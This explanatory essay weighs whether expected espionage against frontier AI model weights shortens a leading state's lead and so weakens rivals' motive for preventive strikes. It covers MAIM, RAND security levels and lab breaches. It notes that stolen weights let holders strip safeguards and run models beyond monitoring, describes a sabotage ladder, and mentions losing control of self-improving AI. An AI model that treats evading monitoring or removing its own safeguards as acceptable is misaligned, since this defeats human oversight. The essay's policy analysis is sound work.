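# Expected theft of AI models as a limit on AI leads and a restraint on preventive strikes

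## What model weights, AI leads and preventive strikes are

American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and Chinese companies build the closest rivals. Some strategists expect that a state far enough ahead in AI could come to dominate the others, and that a rival who saw this coming might attack the leading project before it finished. In this debate, the "leader" is the state with the most capable AI, and the "laggard" is the rival state behind it. One reply to the strategists' worry is that spies will copy the leader's best model soon after its completion, whatever the leader does. The leader would then never stay far ahead for long, and the laggard would have less to gain from an attack. This argument draws its ideas and terms from computer security and deterrence theory.

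### Weights, distillation and open release

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that runs inputs through them. The developer starts with random numbers, feeds the model enormous amounts of data on tens of thousands of chips, and adjusts the numbers repeatedly for months until the outputs are good. The result is a file. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that one recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is three terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

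Stealing a model's weights is closer to stealing a finished bomb than to stealing its blueprint. Soviet spies had a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union could not test its own until August 1949, because it first had to build the reactors and make the plutonium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, points out that whoever holds the weights can use and modify the model without the developer's oversight. They can also remove its safeguards. The developer still has the original and may not notice the theft. A thief needs compute, the chips and data centers on which models run, and Chinese laboratories have less of it than American ones. The weights also don't include the training data, the methods or the ideas for the next model. The paper counts research ideas as a separate secret, and stealing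 those would resemble stealing a blueprint.

Distillation copies a model without access to its weights. The copier sends the leader's model many questions, often through the same service that paying customers use, and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains only part of the original's ability, whereas a thief with the weights would get all of it, including any skill at cyberattacks. The copier also has to pay for a training run. By September 2026 US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) did not think this was the only reason the Chinese were catching up. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was so much weaker than American models at cyberattacks.

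Sources disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own architectural changes. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls K3.1 Pro a plain counterexample to the view that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation, since it improved on K3 after American companies had tightened their defenses. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and Moonshot already had K3 in July.

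Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so nobody has to steal them. Most leading Chinese models are released this way. Publication is permanent, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Open release also makes the model available to everyone, including terrorists, whereas a state that steals a model has its own reasons not to share it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publicly releasing a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it.

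### How far ahead the United States is

Analysts express a lead in AI either as time or as capability. To measure it in months, they find when the leader first had a model as good as the laggard's newest. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released in February. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was therefore four months on the short tasks and just under seven on the long attacks.

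The laggard's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models, so the analyst must choose which one to match it with. Choosing the newer, better model makes the gap look shorter than choosing the older one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's results and compare the lines, which treats both sides alike but hides sudden jumps. Some of the disagreement about China's position comes solely from these differences in method.

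A lead in capability is harder to describe than a lead in months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found in early 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or by 8 index points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, grades cyber skill on a scale where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better solves it about 91% of the time. When progress speeds up, a lead that stays at six months becomes a larger lead in capability, which is what a frightened rival has to worry about.

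For most of the past few years, the American lead over China has been well under a year. Epoch AI estimates that it averaged seven months from 2023 to about the start of 2026, ranging from four to 14. CAISI tested a leading Chinese model in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* placed it about eight months behind. That month, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* said the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost completely closed.

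The Chinese model Kimi K3 sharpened the disagreement. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but K3 beat the newest releases from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week after the launch, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave evidence to the contrary. K3 scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. CAISI had only one benchmark for K3, with 41 tasks, so its estimate of the model's overall cyber skill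 is rough. But a gap that wide is unlikely to be noise, and hacking is among the abilities that matter most to a military.

Measures of the gap have fluctuated since then. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculated that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between open and closed models on its index from 12 points to 3. By December 4 the gap was back to 11 or 12 points because closed models had improved, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a Chinese lag of up to nine months and blamed chip export controls and the crackdown on distillation, among other things. The steadiest recent measure comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which found that the October model performed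 comparably to an American one from June on three new simulated networks and concluded that the gap in cyber skill has "broadly held". Four to nine months seems a fair range for the lag in late 2026, with the lower end better supported.

These estimates compare released models, but a company may have a stronger one in its own data centers, where a spy would look. The published gap also already reflects whatever China takes from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capability (its own chips, talent and data) from what it derives from America through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. If the second part is large, China would need much longer than four to nine months to match an American model on its own, though nobody has a reliable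 figure for how long.

### Preventive attack and decisive advantage

Strategists distinguish preemptive strikes from preventive ones. A state strikes preemptively when it believes an enemy is about to attack. It strikes preventively when it expects no imminent attack but the enemy is growing stronger, and fighting now looks better than fighting or surrendering later. The usual examples are Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed near the border, for preemption, and its bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 for prevention. An attack on a data center where a rival is training a model would be preventive, since a training run is not an attack. Writers on AI do not always keep to this distinction, and *Superintelligence Strategy* uses both words for much the same act.

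Preventive strikes can range from covert sabotage to missile attacks. Covert sabotage is meant to slow a project without its owners learning who did it, or even that it happened. The standard example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. AI training is a rather good target for such sabotage because, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe, the results of a training run are hard to predict even without interference, so a disappointing model need not arouse suspicion. A missile strike, by contrast, is obviously an attack. It destroys chips that take years to replace, may kill people, and forces the victim to decide whether to retaliate.

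The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so large that no rival or group of rivals could resist the state that holds it, would make a state run that risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). Hendrycks and colleagues prefer "strategic monopoly", which they distinguish from a lesser "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in most contests but still has to fear their nuclear weapons. An AI-designed cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure would give its owner subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would require a way to neutralize the nuclear deterrent, such as a working missile defense or a way to find every submarine and mobile launcher.

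In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) show how AI could bring about the submarine case. If AI made undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace by 2040, when the United States would still be taking delivery of submarines built to stay hidden. The example is hypothetical, and Pruet and colleagues found no consensus among security specialists about how much a lead in AI is worth. Some people have argued in widely read essays that even a small lead could be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect depends less on the technology than on how well armed forces absorb it.

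### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the fullest case for expecting preventive attacks on AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. The paper starts from the familiar premise that no authority stands above states, so each must look after its own security. It then describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research. If 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

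If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, including its rivals. If it keeps control, it may gain a strategic monopoly, and a rival's survival would then depend on the leader's goodwill. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a rival great power would disable the project rather than accept either outcome. Their immediate target is a US congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They argue that China would not wait for such a project to succeed.

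They also think the attacker has the easier job. Hypersonic missiles can reach any data center above ground. Building one underground takes three to five times as long and brings the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees can still get in. If every great power knows this, none should try for dominance, because each expects the others to wreck the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they believe it already exists. They set out the means of attack as a ladder:

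| Step | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages; spies on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights; secretly degrades training runs; makes chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Launches cyberattacks on data centers or power plants; deletes code |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centers or the power plants that feed them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centers at once; threatens targets unrelated to AI |

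For the standoff to hold, each side has to know the other's steps of escalation, so that it does not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. The paper also recommends that states build data centers far from cities, leave them unfortified, and accept inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only loosely. Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotaging an AI project before it is finished, so it works only if the rival can see the project and judge how close it is to completion. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place, while Stuxnet, which did, was covert.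 The record they cite therefore supports the lower steps of the ladder much better than the upper ones.

The theft of weights is an odd step on that ladder because it is listed beside acts that damage the leader's project, but it only ends the leader's sole possession of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect to prevent it. They consider security that could keep out a superpower (roughly SL5, the highest level on the research institute RAND's scale for protecting weights) implausible, because it could take years of extreme effort and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They propose guarding weights against terrorists and having the superpowers compete over chip production and drones instead of trying to be the only state with capable AI.

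## The argument that expected theft removes the reason to strike

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, but they also doubt that anyone can keep a superpower's spies away from the weights. These beliefs fit together badly if theft keeps the lead too short for dominance. The argument that it does, and that the laggard therefore has little reason to strike, has six premises:

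1. The laggard will steal the leader's best model.
2. It will do so soon after the leader completes the model.
3. It can then use the copy about as well as the leader does, without much further delay.
4. The gap that remains is too short for the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage.
5. The laggard's leaders believe all of this.
6. Fear of domination is their only motive to strike.

If the first four premises are true, theft keeps the lead too short to be dangerous. It doesn't follow that the laggard will hold back from a strike, because that depends on what its leaders believe. If the United States has secretly made its models impossible to steal, Chinese leaders who still expect to steal the next one will hold back, and may learn too late that they can't get it. If Chinese spies already have a copy, but their leaders don't trust it or think the Americans are hiding something better,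 those leaders may order an unnecessary attack.

The premise about motive is the easiest to doubt, since a state might also attack because it fears the technology itself. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that in 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and for a willingness to bomb any data center that violated it. A state with that fear would be alarmed if another country obtained a copy of the model.

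### When a strike pays

The laggard can match the leader's model by its own work, which takes the independent catch-up time G. Or it can steal the model, which takes the theft lag T, and learn to use it, which takes the absorption time A. It will match the model by whichever route is faster, so the leader's effective lead is

E = min(G, T + A)

Suppose the laggard would need 12 months to match the leader's model on its own, but can steal the model after two months and use it well after another four. The lead is then six months instead of 12. If the laggard could match the model on its own in five months, the lead would be five months and theft would make no difference. Theft therefore matters most when the laggard's own research is far behind, because T + A limits the lead however large G is.

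The leader keeps working in the meantime. If it completes a better model every two months, a laggard that relies on theft with a six-month delay is always three models behind. Whether that gap is dangerous depends on the conversion time D, which is how long the leader must stay ahead to turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage.

Nobody knows these durations in advance, so the laggard has to estimate the probability P that E will exceed D. E will exceed D only if the laggard's research and its spies are both too slow, so the chance of theft can lower P but never raise it.

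Let V be the loss the laggard would suffer from domination, s the chance that a strike would prevent it, and C the expected cost of striking, including retaliation. If the laggard does nothing, its expected loss is P × V. A strike removes a share s of that loss, at a cost of C, so it pays when

s × P × V > C

Suppose s = 0.5, V = 100 and C = 20. A strike is then worthwhile only if P is above 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 0.4. Suppose also that the laggard's leaders think there is a 70% chance that their own research would be too slow. With no chance of theft, P is 0.7 and the expected benefit of a strike is 35, which is more than C, so they attack. If they think their spies would have a 50% chance of being fast enough when their research is too slow, P falls to 0.35. The expected benefit is then only 17.5, which is less than C, so they don't attack.

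If they had given their spies a 40% chance instead of 50%, P would have been 0.42 and they would have attacked. So theft can prevent a strike without being certain, but only if it brings P below the threshold. No government has figures like these, so the inequality is mainly useful for identifying which of the four quantities someone is arguing about.

### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025 Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, reviewed the debate over MAIM and assigned probabilities to its parts in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). For simplicity, the essay treats the United States as the leader and China as the state deciding whether to attack.

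Delaney divides MAIM into three claims. One is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar. Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect this. Chinese awareness of AI should grow as the systems improve, but the Chinese establishment may still find talk of decisive advantages too futuristic. The fear may also be unfounded, since even an early superintelligence might miss dozens of nuclear warheads.

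The next claim is that China, fearing this, will attack. The possible attacks Delaney lists range from hacking and hired saboteurs to the assassination of researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics. Delaney gives this claim about a 60% chance, counting it as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. The United States must then back down rather than risk a third world war, and Delaney gives this about 60% too. Delaney expects the American public to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China to accept limits on its own AI in exchange. But American hawks might prevail, or the government might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

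Multiplying 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 gives about a 25% chance that threats or attacks slow AI by six months or more. Each probability already assumes the claims before it, so the multiplication doesn't require the claims to be independent, though Delaney says they largely are. Delaney treats whether such a standoff would last, and whether anyone should want it, as separate questions.

One reason Delaney gives to doubt that China will attack is that China may trust its ability to follow the leader quickly. If AI improves fairly slowly, or if the laggard can still steal poorly secured weights deep into an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI), a large lead may never open up. The leader would then have no decisive advantage, and the laggard would have no need to attack. But Delaney adds that China has less compute and might not keep up even with the same models. In the terms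 used above, A could be so long that a short T hardly matters.

The theft this brief passage describes would be difficult. The laggard would have to keep stealing, rather than steal once early on, while the models improve faster and faster and the leader has ever more reason to secure them.

The passage also bears on Delaney's 70%, which is the chance that China would expect ruin if the United States alone had superintelligence. Elsewhere Delaney says that only the gap between the two countries' AI matters, not any threshold, and that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remains nearly as good. If China expected to keep stealing American models, it wouldn't expect the United States to have superintelligence alone. So anyone who thinks continued theft is likely should probably put the total below 25%. Delaney doesn't say how far theft alone would lower the total, and explains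 the 60% for an attack by how hard it would be, psychologically and institutionally, to start one. If expected theft halved that 60%, the total would fall to about 13%.

The expectation of theft would reassure some countries more than others. Delaney says Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it can't otherwise compete. Being able to steal a model is little reassurance to a state without the compute to run it, so poor security at American laboratories could reassure China but not Russia.

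Two readers who replied to Delaney online disputed different premises of the argument. One put the chance that China would resort to low-level attacks at 95%, and the chance of direct strikes at only about 20%. This reader thought an ingrained wish for strategic parity would be enough to make China weaken American projects or steal from them, even if it didn't fear a decisive American advantage. If so, some sabotage will continue however confident China is in its spies. The other reader doubted that Chinese leaders would ever be certain enough that they faced ruin to risk a war, since executives at Chinese AI companies could always assure them that they were only a little behind. In that case P is already low, and expected theft can't reduce it much further.

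### Earlier arguments about leaks and openness

The idea that leaks limit an AI project's lead is older than today's AI models. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in blog posts whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% for an AI that programmers had written by hand, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments.

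Hanson's "Friendliness Factors" already contained most of the argument that leaks limit a competitor's lead. It listed 15 things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, including leaks. The more competitors learn about each other's efforts, the more they copy the best ones, and shared technical standards make the leaked information easier to use. Hanson advised anyone who feared domination by a single competitor to encourage whatever narrows the differences between competitors.

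Six days later, in "Emulations Go Foom", he applied the idea to software copies of human brains, which he expected to arrive before other forms of human-level AI. He doubted that the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. He argued that humans had gained a vast lead over other animals because innovations hardly leak between species, while the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because others could learn their methods.

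Carl Shulman, who also took part in the debate, replied that organizations commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months. He thought the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathized with communism, and that its security worked better against Nazi Germany. T therefore depends on who the thief is as well as on how good the security is. Shulman also imagined a state whose emulated researchers thought thousands or millions of times faster than people and were ready to extend their control over the planet within days. If D is only days, a T of a few months means the theft would come too late to matter.

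Hanson replied that he hadn't claimed secrets are never kept, only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. That claim is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a project could leak far more than that and still leak too slowly.

Yudkowsky objected that AI programs differ too much in design for one to use improvements made to another, so a self-improving AI would keep its gains to itself. Stealing weights avoids this problem because the thief takes the whole system and doesn't have to fit a piece of it into a different one. The objection is stronger against leaks of ideas, which are mostly what Hanson had in mind. Such leaks shorten G, the time the laggard needs to build its own model.

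Hanson came closest to the full argument in "Wrapping Up", from December 2008. He wrote there that leaks would limit inequality between AI developers, and that most people who thought a plan to take over the world with AI could succeed would see its announcement as an act of war. He didn't say that leaks, by making such a plan less likely to succeed, would give others less reason to go to war over it.

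Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), asked what would happen if developers chose to publish their code and discoveries. He reasoned that if all developers had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in compute and data. The race would be closer, and a single developer would be less likely to monopolize the benefits. A "singleton", a world order with one decision-making authority at the top, would also be less likely. Bostrom also allowed for something like A, because copying an idea takes time and effort, and its originator may have a brief monopoly even after publishing it.

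He also pointed out that a short lead leaves less time for safety work. If a developer needs six more months to make a finished AI safe, it can take them with a lead of a year, but with a lead of a few weeks, someone less careful would overtake it. A lead limited by theft would have the same drawback, so even if theft prevented strikes, it might make an accident more likely.

Bostrom was writing about voluntary publication, and his reasoning applies only partly to theft. A rival government can download a published model and see for itself that it has caught up, so openness satisfies the premise about belief almost automatically. When spies steal a model, a handful of officials know, and they have to persuade their leaders both that the copy works and that the spies will succeed again next time. Whether the premise holds then depends on how much those leaders trust their intelligence service.

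### Whether strikes are credible anyway

Expected theft can only restrain a state that would otherwise strike, and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that any state would. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he restates a critique of MAIM that he wrote with two RAND colleagues. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that neither could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack, they add, could prevent it. Mazarr thinks a doctrine of threatening such strikes would be dangerous as well as ineffective, since each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might misread what it saw.

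If they are right, s is small and C is enormous. With s = 0.2, C = 50 and V still at 100, a strike would be worthwhile only if P were above 2.5, which is impossible because P is a probability. The laggard would hold back however much it feared domination, whether or not it expected to steal the leader's models. Delaney adds a reason to think C is that high. China apparently has no way to hit American data centers with long-range missiles that the United States would know weren't nuclear.

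But the critique's hundreds of targets apply to an attack on a whole national AI industry. A state that only wanted to delay one project would need to hit far fewer, and Delaney notes that compute is currently very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage. The critique also applies much less to hacking, which states already do to each other routinely. Suppose a covert cyberattack has the same 0.2 chance of preventing domination but costs only 2. It is worthwhile whenever P is above 0.1. In the earlier example, hopes of theft cut P from 0.7 to 0.35, which was enough to prevent a strike costing 20 but wouldn't prevent this cyberattack.

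Expected theft therefore has little effect on whether a laggard launches the most or least extreme attacks. Strikes on hundreds of sites are too risky whatever the laggard fears, and covert hacking carries so little risk that even a modest fear is enough to justify it. Expected theft can make a difference to attacks between these extremes, which are possible but risky, such as an open cyberattack on a data center's power supply, an explosion set by hired criminals, or a limited missile strike during a war over Taiwan, when Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish. Theft's role is much smaller than the argument first suggests, but it is still important because these intermediate attacks could turn a hacking campaign into a war.

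Mazarr also doubts that the laggard would have much to fear. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give anyone hegemony. In his view, neither government seems to expect such a moment now. But he accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that leaders who came to expect a sudden, decisive advantage might be tempted to attack. Expected theft would matter most to such leaders.

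In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend MAIM against critics including Peter Wildeford and Delaney, who had questioned in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* whether one state could get a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely, and that the rivals couldn't trust any promise not to do so. This is a good reason to think V is very large, but it also makes the danger depend on sole access, which a successful theft would end. People who agree with Hendrycks about the danger therefore have the most reason to take the argument from theft seriously, provided the thief can get and use the model before the leader has had sole access for too long.

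## How soon a frontier model would be stolen

The argument from theft assumes that the laggard will steal the leader's best model, and that it will do so soon after the leader completes it. These premises need separate evidence. Weak security makes it likely that spies will get in eventually, but they might need two weeks or two years, and the argument works only if the theft lag T is short.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

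Most people who discuss the security of weights use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND (2024). Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and eight senior members of security teams at leading AI companies. The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, from ordinary hacking to bribery, tampering with suppliers' equipment and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. The experts estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each method against an average technology company.

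RAND classifies attacks by the skill and resources behind each operation, so the same state can fall into two classes, depending on how hard it tries. Each of the five security levels corresponds to one class of attack:

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Standard commercial security products |
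| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers; low-priority attacks by capable groups | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
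| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Measures that did not yet exist in 2024, and government help |

A leading state can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but it saves its best people and tools for a few targets. Jeffrey Ladish (2024) suggested in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that SL4 might protect a company ranked 400th on China's list of priorities. A government that feared domination would put the leader's best model near the top of its list, so probably only SL5 would keep its spies out for long.

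The experts' estimates apply to a single operation, but a state can try more than once. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 67%.

RAND's experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Many of them said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so RAND warns that its assessments may underestimate the threat. The scale is therefore least certain for states, the attackers who matter most to this argument. An attacker whom RAND would have put in a low class in 2024 may also belong in a higher one now. Anthropic (2026), in a report on hackers who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026, found that AI had collapsed the gap in labor and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Defenders have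 the same AI tools, though, so it's unclear whether T has become shorter or longer.

### How secure the laboratories are

In February 2024 Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, guessed that most AI laboratories were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Assessments from late 2026 were only slightly better. The Financial Times reported on December 4 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta 2026) describes the same assessments as placing both companies below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3 and that their security was well below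 what China's capabilities called for.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact level, but it makes little difference to state theft. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in its own August risk report that its safeguards were not meant to cover state attackers who chain together new zero-days (flaws that a software's maker doesn't yet know about), and that no frontier developer could stop them. The difference between SL3 and just below it matters for criminals, but a laboratory at either level has no defense designed to stop China's best hackers.

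Ladish thinks advanced states can compromise almost any target, but that each attack is expensive. A state that uses a zero-day risks revealing it, and may then have to spend millions of dollars to find another. These costs protect ordinary companies quite well, because a state has to choose its targets, but they would do little to protect a model that the state's leaders saw as a threat to their survival.

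AI companies' plans give little reason to expect security that can withstand states soon. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes the companies' promises before Anthropic's latest policy. Anthropic said it would protect weights from states by the time AI could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Google DeepMind planned security no higher than SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. The post concluded that no company seemed on track.

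In May 2025 Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or anyone a state had recruited or compromised. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the third version of the policy requires protection against insiders again. It also reports that the policy's recommendations for the whole industry name SL4 and say companies should guard against the chief executive too. But these recommendations don't commit Anthropic to meeting SL4 by any date, and SL4 isn't meant to stop a top-priority operation.

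### Known and suspected thefts

No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. RAND counted one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024. Both spread openly online, whereas a spy service that wanted a model for itself would keep it secret.

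Intruders have reached other parts of the industry. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 post, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. The post also places the leading companies at roughly SL3. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes a break-in by three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm. Suppliers are exposed too. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and hackers linked to North Korea carried out one of the largest attacks in the same wave. Ladish notes that Chinese spies seeking designs for the American F-35 fighter likewise got in through less secure contractors.

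Breaking into a company is easier than copying its model weights, and using a model without permission is different from both. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few workers at outside data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to use models without permission, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip and contained the access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes. It could do this because the model was still on its own machines, whereas a company can't switch off a stolen copy. More worryingly, the route had been open for several weeks before anyone told Anthropic.

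The consultancy Gladstone AI judged in an April 2025 report that China's spies and signals intelligence probably already gave it access to American model weights and architectures. Arnold (2025), who cites the report in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points to no particular stolen model, and the judgment is an estimate of what Chinese intelligence can do. US agencies' September 2026 accusations against Chinese companies concerned distillation, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

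The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Ladish points out that most names on leaked NSA target lists never appeared in public reports of hacking. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that China has stolen a frontier model at 50%, and expects nine in ten such thefts to stay secret. Hearing of no theft should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 47%. Kimi K3's poor results at hacking are a further hint that Moonshot wasn't using a stolen copy of a top American model. But an intelligence service that had one might well keep it from Chinese companies, since wide use would increase the risk of discovery.

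### Unreleased models and lasting access

T is the time from a model's completion to its theft, so it includes the time before the public hears of the model. If a company uses a new model internally for four months, releases it, and the weights are stolen two months later, T is six months, though analysts who counted from the release would think it was two.

A developer may never release its most capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains and tests without intending to release.

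Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the theft of unreleased models is the real risk to American interests. A laggard can already pay to use a released model, or train its own model on the answers. It can do neither with an internal model, so it gains much more by stealing one. Internal models may also be the ones that speed up AI research, which is the most likely way for a leader to turn a short lead into a long one. If spies could steal only released models, the leader might still gain a decisive advantage with an internal one.

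It is hard to know whether internal models are easier to steal than released ones. Researchers who are still changing a model often need more access to it than employees who only ask it questions, and each extra person with access gives spies another person to bribe or impersonate. But because an internal model has no customers, a company could keep it in one isolated data center without disrupting its business, which it can't do with a product that must always be available.

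A single theft also loses value as the leader builds newer models. If the leader builds one every two months, as in the earlier example, spies who copy a model in January and never get in again will have a copy three models out of date by July. The laggard can still use it, perhaps even to speed up its own research, but its leaders can no longer take the copy as evidence that they are close behind.

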